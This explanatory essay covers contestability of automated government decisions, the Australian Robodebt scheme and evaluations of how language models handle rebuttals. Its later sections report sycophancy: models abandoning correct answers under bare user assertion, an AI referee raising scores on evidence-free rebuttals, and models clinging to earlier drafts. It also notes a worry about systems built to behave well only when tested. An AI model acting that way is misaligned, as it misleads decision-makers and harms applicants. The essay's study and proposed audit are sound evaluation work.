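The government's strongest argument is delay. If drivers kept their licences while the agency waited for replies, 4,600 people it was right to refuse would keep driving for two more weeks. Most might have failed to send in a medical certificate, but if 2% were dangerous, 92 dangerous drivers would be carrying passengers. The agency could suspend those drivers immediately and hear them afterwards. It would also suspend Harris, because his draft alleges an assault. In urgent cases the agency should therefore send the evidence on the day of the suspension and look at the reply the next day, since an officer needs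 only a minute to compare a passport with a newspaper report.

The calculation also depends heavily on how officials treat replies. If they accepted 5% of the sound ones instead of 75%, the procedure would prevent only 12 wrong refusals, at more than £9,400 each, and would barely be worth its cost. Officials could also wrongly renew about 55 licences if they accepted 3% of the 1,840 replies from drivers who should be refused. The figures assume that the agency must still justify each refusal when a driver doesn't reply, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of proof on the people it wrote to.

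Real agencies would struggle to estimate these numbers. In *Mathews*, the parties argued over how often appeals against the agency's decisions succeeded. The success rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the court declined to rely on either figure.

### Explaining a decision and contesting it

Three papers from 2026 argue that people need more than an explanation to get a wrong decision changed. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows what led to the decision, but she cannot check the score, compare it with other people's or test whether different facts would have changed it.

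Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the people challenging the decision had obtained evidence about the system. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to this evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference. In four cases challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four challenges failed.

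Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes success, since lawyers take on strong cases and strong cases tend to obtain evidence. The coding makes this problem worse, because Stewart recorded borderline cases as partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims stayed general. People with a good case can usually be specific, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. One person did all the coding, and the number of finished cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. The figures are more useful for describing which disputes succeed than for estimating what disclosure would achieve.

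Stewart proposes a right to test the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same model and see how the result changed. In the paper's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The higher score would not automatically reverse the decision, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

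Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and an explanation reveals that it would have approved her if she had asked for more money. That is odd, so the model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that three common types of explanation can establish only that the model is wrong somewhere near a person's case, even when the person's intuition about what is odd is correct.

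The same doubt applies to Maria's test if she wants to prove that she was a good candidate, because 0.71 may be the score that is wrong. It does not apply if she is complaining of age discrimination, because she is then objecting that her age changed the result and does not need to know which score was right. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and ask what evidence should persuade deciders by the deciders' own standards. They identify three kinds.

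Developers make arbitrary choices in training, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose ten such models assess a loan applicant, and six refuse her while four approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least four models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This is a good reason to look at her case again, but it does not show that she deserves the loan, since the six models may be right.

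Incorrect data is a stronger ground for contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues mention cases where the public records used belong to someone else with the same name, as happened to Harris. They recommend telling people what data the decider used and letting them run the model again with corrected data. If the correction changes the result, a decider who trusts the model has no good reason to keep the original decision.

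The third kind is evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that deciders who use additional evidence make no more mistakes on average than deciders who ignore it, if both make the best possible use of the evidence they have. Real deciders may not meet that condition. A model trained only on finished essays cannot judge handwritten notes, so a person has to decide how much weight to give them, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often becomes a negotiation.

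Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this, partly because Article 22(3) lets them express their point of view. They fairly describe what the right would need to include to be useful. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the court required only an explanation and gave the customer no right to run the model herself.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more optimistic about the kind of explanation the court suggested, which describes how different facts would have changed the result. They ask whether an explanation gives a person enough to demand a review, not whether it proves the decision wrong. This lower standard explains much of their disagreement with Freiesleben and colleagues. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" should be enough to start a review, whether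 or not the applicant should have been offered one.

Many such statements can be true at once. An employer could tell the same applicant, just as truthfully and with much less embarrassment, that one more internship would have got him the interview. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own questions, as Stewart does. But they doubt that most people would know what to ask, and suggest that trained case workers help them. Stewart presents testing as quick and requiring no lawyer, but concedes in an appendix that most people may need professional help. Huang and Grote are more realistic about this, though a case worker for each dispute would cost far more than the £40 reply in the invented example.

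Stewart's estimate of the burden is probably too low. It relies on the roughly 8 million disputes a year under the FCRA, which is 4% of the 200 million Americans who use credit, at $5 to $10 each. Most of those 200 million people had not just been refused, and people who have been are much more likely to object. A dispute that costs $5 to handle also cannot have involved much checking.

The papers also differ over how much to trust the decision-maker. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a good objection helps both sides. Huang and Grote expect the two sides to have opposing interests. Stewart goes further and worries that companies might build software that behaves well only during testing, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. All of these situations occur. A council gains nothing from refusing the wrong Paul Harris, but a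 company facing a discrimination claim could lose a lot by giving a revealing answer.

All three papers are mainly about models that turn a fixed list of facts into a score, and about people who object after a decision. Stewart places the FCRA among the laws that give people an explanation but not the evidence. This is fair for credit refusals, but it overlooks the employment rule, which requires employers to give applicants the report itself before acting on it.

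Huang and Grote come closest to recommending that approach. In their example, a bank's system rejects Aisha's mortgage application because the bank's records overstate her debts. An explanation might reveal the error, but only if it mentioned debt. They conclude that the bank would do better to ask her to confirm that its records are correct. This would take only one message, which the bank could send before running the model. A council that uses an AI agent cannot ask so early, because it does not know what the agent will find. It would have to send Harris the article after the search and before the officer signs.

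## Robodebt: people were asked to reply and the debts were still wrong

Sending a notice before a decision does little good if people cannot tell from it what the mistake is. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government wrote to people who had claimed welfare benefits, before deciding that they owed money, and asked them to explain why their reported income differed from tax records. It still raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

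Australians call the scheme Robodebt. Its software only matched two databases and did simple arithmetic, with no language model or document search. But the council in Paul Harris's case made a similar mistake when it drew a false conclusion from an accurate record.

### An income that nobody earned

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their income every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Employers report each person's total pay for the tax year to the tax office. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a step called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

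Nina Ward, a fictional warehouse worker, earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2011. (All sums are in Australian dollars.) The job then ended, and she claimed benefits from January to June 2012, truthfully reporting no income. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
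|---|---|---|
| Ward's real pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real pay | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | She did not claim | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |

The software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, or $5,850 in all. A 10% penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

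Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that few benefit recipients earn so steadily. Many don't work standard hours, and a student's academic year spans two tax years.

The software often averaged income over the employment dates the employer supplied. Ward would have been safe if her employer had recorded that she left in December, but not if it had entered the whole tax year.

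### From the letter to the tax refund

In early 2017, five years after her claim, Ward gets a letter. According to Justice Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, these letters told people that tax office information differed from what they had reported to Centrelink, and that they had to confirm or update their income by a set date. Otherwise, the government would rely on the tax office's information, which might result in a debt. Ward cannot tell from this warning that Centrelink will treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight when she had no job.

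She goes online and sees that her employer reported a total of $26,000. The total is right, so she may well confirm it. But according to the Royal Commission passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Centrelink averaged the figure whether people agreed with it, did not respond or could not explain the difference. She could therefore answer honestly and still be given a debt she does not owe.

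To prevent this, Ward needs payslips or bank statements from 2011. Justice Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty finding such records. If she sends nothing, or too little, Centrelink demands the money in a second letter, which also mentions her right to a review. It could then deduct the debt from her current benefits, take her tax refund or recover money from her bank account.

Deanna Amato, a council employee, never had a chance to use the form, because Centrelink had written to her old address. She learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87 (Carney, 2019). Centrelink claimed she owed $2,754 for a study allowance paid in 2012. It had also added a penalty because it had not heard from her, according to the *Explainer* (2019) by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

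The government conceded shortly before the hearing, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders agreed by both sides. The court declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that Amato owed the debt. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. Amato had already got her money back, and the government agreed to pay her $92 in interest. It had stopped raising debts on averaging alone about a week before the orders.

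### What it cost

| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | Unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people | At least $1.763 billion |
| 2015 to 2019 | Money recovered from about 381,000 of them | About $751 million |
| 2020 | Government promises to cancel the debts and refund the money | The sums above |
| June 2021 | Federal Court approves the first class action settlement | $112 million |
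| June 2026 | Federal Court approves a second settlement | Up to $548.5 million |

The first four rows come from Justice Murphy's judgment. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at $1.751 billion in cancelled debts and $746 million in refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion, which matches the cancelled debts plus the two settlements. Much of that total is therefore money the government never had a right to collect.

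The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A proposal to Cabinet the next year avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging, and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission also found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

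The Commission made public documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. This led to the second settlement, which includes up to $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach (2026) approved the settlement without a trial in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, so no court has ruled on the claim.

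### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff examined a person's file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that the result was accurate. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves.

Officials told the Ombudsman in 2018 that averaging was the best available evidence, and that they used it only when people had not taken the chance to provide information. This defence has some merit, because people usually know their own work history better than an official does, and Centrelink had hundreds of thousands of files to check. But averaging was often the best evidence available only because Centrelink had stopped asking employers for anything better. It could demand payroll records by law, whereas Ward could only have asked a former employer to provide them.

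An annual total is also very weak evidence of what a person earned in one fortnight unless something else shows that their pay was steady. The declarations in the first class action follow this reasoning and treat a debt as invalid where the government relied solely on tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

### What silence proves

When Ward does not reply, Centrelink uses her silence in place of the evidence it lacks. Silence can be evidence of a debt, since people who know they owe money may be less likely to reply. But it is weak evidence when many others don't reply because they have moved house, didn't understand the letter or couldn't find their payslips.

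Suppose the software proposes 100 debts, of which 60 are wrong. This is similar to the Royal Commission's conclusion, based on Centrelink's own pilot, that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Suppose also, using invented reply rates, that 50% of people with correct debts and 40% of people with wrong ones do not reply.

- Correct debts with no reply: 40 × 0.5 = 20
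- Wrong debts with no reply: 60 × 0.4 = 24

Of the 44 debts that nobody answers, 24 (55%) are wrong. The chance that a debt is wrong falls only from 60% to 55% when nobody answers it, yet Centrelink would have enforced all 44.

The second settlement also excludes people who do not respond. The first did not require registration, but under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who did not register for the second by 6 March 2026 could not claim. One objector pointed out that many of the people affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise that they had to register this time. Justice Beach accepted registrations up to 15 May, and SBS News reports that about 125,000 people had registered by June. About 446,000 people had debts that qualified as unlawful under the categories in the first settlement, so at most about 28% of those eligible for the second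 can have registered.

Registration makes sense for people seeking compensation for psychiatric harm, since someone has to assess their claims. It is harder to justify for the fixed $1,750 payment to people the government took money from, because they do not have to provide evidence and the government already has records of what it took.

### Replies that fixed one debt at a time

Some people found their payslips, and Centrelink used them to recalculate their debts, which produced lawful figures. But each reply corrected only one person's debt, and Centrelink kept using the same method for everyone else. This may have helped the scheme survive, because the people best able to expose the mistake had less reason to keep complaining once Centrelink had fixed their own debts.

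Appeals had the same weakness. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither followed these rulings nor appealed them, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years. Justice Murphy observed that a government appeal would have let a court decide whether the method was legal. People who received letters could not have known about the lawyers' 2014 warning.

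Supporters of disclosure could fairly object that Robodebt never gave people proper notice, because it showed them the tax figure without the conclusion Centrelink would draw from it. A better letter would have saved Ward, but it would not have helped Amato if sent to her old address, and it would not have made the method lawful for people who were too ill or frightened to answer.

### What a reply procedure needs

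These failures suggest seven conditions for an AI system that asks people to reply before it decides, or before an official signs its draft.

1. The decider has enough evidence to justify the decision before writing to anyone.
2. The notice states the conclusion in a sentence that the person can confirm or deny, and includes the source. Ward's would read "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight from July 2011 to June 2012."
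3. The decider checks that the notice arrived, and tries another address or a phone call if nobody answers.
4. The decider collects any records that it can get more easily than the person can.
5. Silence leaves the evidence as it was.
6. Except in emergencies, the decider does not act against the person until someone has considered the reply.
7. Successful replies and appeals lead the decider to check other cases that used the same method.

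An official using a language model could easily fail to meet the first condition, because a model can write a confident-sounding draft from weak evidence. The second is easier to meet if the system keeps an evidence file. In Harris's case, the council should have sent him the researcher's note that "the applicant has a 2019 conviction for assaulting a passenger."

The seventh condition also requires the decider to check the cases of people who never reply, since those who do may have better records or more help. An agency could pick 200 unanswered cases at random and get the payroll records itself. If it found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all unanswered cases were wrong. If 60% were wrong, it would almost certainly find a mistake in the first ten it checked.

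This check is more important for AI than it was for Robodebt. Anyone could have found the flaw in averaging with simple arithmetic, and it affected everyone with uneven earnings in much the same way. An AI agent might confuse two people in one case and misread a date in the next, so complaints about it may not look connected. The agency would need to sort them by type of mistake to notice a pattern.

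### Reforms since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and several would help meet these conditions. It proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit automated systems. It said Centrelink's parent agency should not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this, and should tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. The Commission called for clear language but did not specify what a notice must contain.

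The government accepted most of the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. Parliament replaced the tribunal in October 2024 and revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors how government decisions are reviewed. The following month the government began consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law that exempts payments under the second settlement from tax and from benefit income tests, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

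From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs and the kinds of personal information involved. This would help journalists and researchers find schemes like Robodebt sooner. But Ward would not have learned from such a policy that Centrelink believed she had earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed.

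## Testing whether a rebuttal changes the outcome

Asking for replies makes decisions more accurate only if the AI system can tell good replies from bad ones. Suppose the council avoids Robodebt's mistakes. It sends Paul Harris the trial report before deciding, he emails back a photograph of his passport, and the system reads his reply before the officer signs. The system might still recommend refusal. It might also drop the refusal for any driver who replies confidently, including those who do have convictions. That second fault is a form of sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

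### One answer against another

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how eight models respond when someone disputes their answers. The models included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three versions of Llama, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects.

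1. Each model answers the questions and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers pick out questions on which two models disagree. One model's answer becomes the original and the other's becomes the challenge. If the original is wrong, they choose a challenger that got the question right.
3. They send the challenge to the first model as a user's next message and record whether it switches to the challenger's answer.
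4. In a separate session, they show the same model both answers together and ask which is more accurate.

They also shortened or reworded the challenge. The table gives the average percentage of challenges that the models accepted. The correction rate is the acceptance rate when the original answer was wrong minus the rate when it was right. Some figures differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Form of the challenge | All cases | Original wrong | Original right | Correction rate |
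|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6 | 55.7 | 31.1 | 24.6 |
| Full reasoning | 56.1 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 21.1 |
| Half of the reasoning | 43.3 | 51.9 | 34.3 | 17.6 |
| Answer only, formally worded | 24.1 | 31.7 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Short remark on where the arguments diverge | 48.6 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 20.8 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X" | 53.8 | 64.5 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be X" | 84.5 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 17.1 |

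The models did respond to the quality of an argument. They changed their answers more often when they had been wrong, whatever form the challenge took. Another model scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. Successful challenges scored an average of 0.89 points higher than the original arguments, and unsuccessful ones averaged 2.58 points lower.

But "The answer should be X" contains no argument, and the model accepted it 84.5% of the time. It accepted the formal version, which also gave only an answer, 24.1% of the time. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to the casual, assertive tone, but some of it may come from the formal message's added instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account. Small changes in wording also had large effects in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined an earlier benchmark using small models.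 Naming an answer in the objection raised the rate at which the models followed it by 14 to 50 percentage points.

Side-by-side judging had the best correction rate, but it also made the models less likely to accept good challenges. Acceptance fell by 14 points when the original was right and by 11 points when it was wrong. A council that adopted it would make fewer mistakes overall, but people in Harris's position would do slightly worse.

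### A hundred refusals

Suppose a system drafts 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong, and all 100 people send a persuasive reply. If *a* is the acceptance rate for wrong refusals and *b* the rate for right ones, the number of mistakes after the replies is

20 × (1 − *a*) + 80 × *b*

At the rates for full reasoning in conversation, the total is 20 × 0.336 + 80 × 0.452 = 6.7 + 36.2, or about 43. At the rates for side-by-side judging, it is 8.9 + 24.9, or about 34. If everyone wrote "The answer should be approval" and the models behaved as they did in the experiment, the total would be 62.

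In conversation, hearing from everyone would therefore more than double the mistakes, even though the correction rate is positive, because there are four times as many right refusals to spoil as wrong ones to fix. About half the original answers in the experiment were wrong, so the same rates would reduce the mistakes there from 50 to about 39. Replies reduce the total only if the share of wrong refusals is above *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is 41% in conversation and 36% side by side.

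The 43 mistakes also differ in kind from the original 20. Only seven people are still wrongly refused, but the council has renewed 36 licences that it should have refused. If the council judged the procedure by drivers' complaints, it would conclude that the procedure was working very well.

This result depends on the assumption that everyone replies persuasively. If all 20 wrongly refused drivers reply persuasively but fewer than about 37% of the others do, the total number of mistakes falls. A man who really was convicted of assault will find it hard to argue convincingly that he was not.

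### What exam questions leave out

The 43 and 34 are illustrations, not forecasts, because Kim and Khashabi kept only questions on which models disagreed, and these are probably harder than average. Models may be less likely to abandon a correct answer to an easy question, so 45.2% may be too high for ordinary cases. Kim and Khashabi also point out that weaker models were more likely to face answers from stronger ones.

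Every challenge to a wrong answer was correct, but real replies won't always be. Harris might send an angry letter about his eleven years of good service and never mention that the convicted man is someone else. Rejecting this letter would leave a wrong refusal in place, but the letter would not have given the system a good reason to reverse it.

The biggest difference is that the challenges contained no new facts. The models already had the question and whatever they had learned in training, and the challenger had only reasoned differently. Such a challenge can still help. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 mini, set to do very little reasoning, got nothing right at first but was correct in two thirds of its second answers after a rebuttal. But Harris's passport contains a date of birth that the council did not have. That should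 be more likely to change a capable model's answer than a second opinion on a logic puzzle, though the experiment cannot show whether it would.

### How far an answer should move

Models revise their answers in response to all sorts of text in their input, which is often useful. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy occurs when a model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. They think the usual explanation, that people give high ratings to answers that agree with them and developers train models on those ratings, puts too much emphasis on the user's approval.

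An October 2026 experiment tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, on questions they had answered correctly. It added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and attributed it to the user, an expert, a textbook, a lookup tool or another source. The more credible sources changed far more answers than the user did. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. This is decent evidence that models don't calculate how to please their audience, though training on ratings could still have produced a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

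Models that resist bad replies tend to be less open to good ones. Shapira and colleagues ran another test in which half the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were only 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources. In an extreme example from *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained only to resist pressure did so every time but almost never changed its answer when the evidence justified a change.

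A council that chose the model least likely to give way to applicants might therefore get one that rarely changes its answer for anyone. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 5, because the "credible source" was just a sentence such as "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as C", which gives a model less evidence than a passport does.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to work out how far an answer should move. They ask a model how likely a conclusion is before and after it sees some evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that would be consistent with the model's other estimates:

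P(*X* given *E*) = P(*E* given *X*) × P(*X*) / [P(*E* given *X*) × P(*X*) + P(*E* given not *X*) × (1 − P(*X*))]

Suppose the system puts the probability that Harris, the applicant, is the convicted man at 0.9. If he sends only a denial, and the system estimates that 80% of correctly matched applicants and all wrongly matched ones would do the same, the probability should fall only to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10) ≈ 0.88. If he instead sends his passport, which shows a different date of birth, the system estimates a 2% chance of receiving such a passport if he is the convicted man and a 95% chance if he is not. The probability should then fall from 0.9 to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.095) ≈ 0.16. A system that reduced it to 0.5 in both cases would give too much weight to the denial and too little to the passport.

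BASIL also compares models' estimates when nobody, a named third party or the user holds an opinion. The difference between the last two shows how much extra weight a model gives an opinion because it is the user's. In one set of tests, this extra weight would move a probability of 50% to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 65% for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The extra movement usually made estimates worse when a model had already moved too far, but better when it had moved too little.

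The measure needs no answer key, which is useful for questions such as whether someone is a fit and proper person. But it tests consistency, not truth. If a model wrongly estimated that the convicted man was just as likely to have Harris's passport, it could ignore the passport and still get a perfect score.

### Keeping the first answer

For someone who has been wrongly refused, the greater danger is that the system repeats its original answer. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested this with questions about videos, in which later clues sometimes ruled out an earlier answer. When this happened, fourteen open models repeated the answer that the latest clue had just ruled out 29 to 65% of the time. Four leading commercial models did so 15 to 29% of the time, and moved to an answer that fitted the clues only 39 to 62% of the time. Videos are very different from licence applications, but in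 both cases the contrary evidence comes after the first answer.

Models also give extra weight to text described as their own. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments for wrong answers to questions the models had answered correctly. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the share of correct answers it abandoned by 7 percentage points on average. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, likewise found that models were more influenced by positions presented as their own earlier judgments. If a council shows a model its previous draft and labels it as the model's own, the label may give the draft an advantage over Harris's reply regardless of the evidence.

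Wang and Koch tested models on moral dilemmas with answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and found that the models moved readily towards nearby positions but much less towards distant ones. The pattern did not carry over to factual questions, so it should not affect a dispute about identity. It could matter for a driver who has a genuine old conviction and asks the council to overlook it. He might do better to request a one-year licence with conditions than a full renewal, even if he deserves the renewal.

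A model can also mention a problem without acting on it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in research papers and asked AI reviewers to assess them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some reviewers may have copied a number without noticing that it contradicted the rest of the paper. Either way, a draft can describe Harris's passport accurately without the passport having affected the recommendation.

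### Results on current models

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) gave thirteen models correct solutions to engineering problems, along with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong and claimed that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems the models had solved themselves, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, while the open model GLM-5.3-Flash did so 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-best result, but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions.

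These figures reflect more than sycophancy. A professor and an answer key are evidence, so a model has some reason to look again, although it could have checked the work itself. The researchers also acknowledge that they never asked the models a neutral question about the same correct work, so they don't know how many solutions the models would have rejected anyway.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in longer conversations, with another model playing a user who kept pressing for a particular answer. Under an ordinary prompt, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The researchers favoured scenarios in which another model had already failed, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The most common failure was giving way to pressure without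 new evidence. The opposite failure, refusing to change position when the evidence justified it, did not occur in any of the 16 test runs.

That is encouraging for Harris, but the scenarios were designed mainly to provoke agreement. They covered everyday advice, and changing position often meant agreeing with the person in the conversation. We can infer less from them about whether a model would drop a refusal it had drafted from a file of apparently solid evidence.

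A prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. It also made the models more likely to ignore or dismiss people's feelings. Prompts do not always work. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), telling a four-billion-parameter model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

Peer review allows a rough comparison between AI and people, because authors can answer their reviewers before a conference decides on their papers. *When AI reviews science* (2026) sent an AI referee confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence, and it raised the scores of 81% of the papers and lowered none. Human reviewers change their scores much less often. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that 17 to 23% of scores at one large machine-learning conference rose after the authors replied, and about 1% fell. *From peer review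 nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 29.7% of the reviews it studied changed their overall score. The human reviewers had more reason to change their scores, since they were reading real replies, some of which presumably contained good points. But their low rate of change doesn't prove good judgment, because some reviewers may have been too reluctant to admit a mistake.

None of these studies measured how current models respond to valid and invalid replies in real administrative cases. Models differ so much that a council cannot rely on an average and has to test the system it intends to use.

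### When a sound reply should change nothing

Suppose a council refuses a driver a licence because of a conviction and a failed eyesight test. He proves that the conviction belongs to someone else, but he still cannot see well enough to drive. The council should still refuse him, and a court would probably treat its mistake about the conviction as immaterial. The mistake would probably matter if the council had relied on a second report of the same trial instead of the eyesight test, because his proof would answer both reports.

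*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models on a simple version of this problem. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw the priority. In other cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

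Every model answered the original question correctly. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They often dropped the conclusion along with the reason, even though another reason still supported it. Letting them write out brief reasoning raised accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about 3 points on average across four sets of tasks. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well do better on such an easy task.

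If a council counted it as a fault whenever a valid reply failed to change the outcome, it would favour models that make this mistake. It should decide the right outcome for each test case in advance. It should also check the reasons, because the driver with poor eyesight is entitled to a refusal that no longer describes him as a violent criminal. Otherwise the conviction may stay on his file and count against him the next time he applies.

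### An audit

A council could test its system before using it on real applicants, and repeat the test regularly.

1. Collect cases with a known right outcome, such as old files that a tribunal has reviewed. Include wrong refusals, right refusals, and refusals with more than one ground.
2. Write replies in matched pairs. In Harris's case, the valid reply encloses a passport whose date of birth differs from the convicted man's, and the invalid one encloses a passport with the same date of birth. The letters are otherwise identical.
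3. Run each case without a reply, and again with a polite letter that says nothing relevant. This shows how often the outcome changes by chance or because any letter arrived.
4. Run every version about twenty times.
5. Compare a model that continues from its own draft with a fresh judge.
6. Report how often the system rejects valid replies that should change the outcome, and separately how often it accepts invalid ones.

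Repeated runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same input. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model gives way in 20% of runs, a test that uses only its most likely answer will show 0%. They also found that moving the answer-format instruction could raise or lower this rate, depending on the model, so the council should test the exact prompts it will use.

The fresh judge is a model in a new session that sees the evidence, the rules, the notice sent to the driver and his reply, but not the earlier draft. It decides the case from the beginning, with no previous answer to defend. If the council instead wants the judge to compare two positions, it should present them in random order without saying who wrote them. The council should choose the model with particular care, because Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their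 correct answers, depending much more on which model was challenged than on which had written the argument. The judge should also have room to reason before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* found a trade-off between resisting bad challenges and accepting good ones when small models had to be brief, but not when they could finish their reasoning.

A single correction rate would leave out most of what the council needs to know. In the earlier example, 400 of the national agency's 5,000 draft refusals are wrong. Here we assume that everyone replies, and the acceptance rates are invented.

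| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts valid replies to wrong refusals | 95% | 65% |
| Accepts invalid replies to right refusals | 35% | 5% |
| Correction rate | 60 points | 60 points |
| People still wrongly refused | 20 | 140 |
| People wrongly renewed | 1,610 | 230 |

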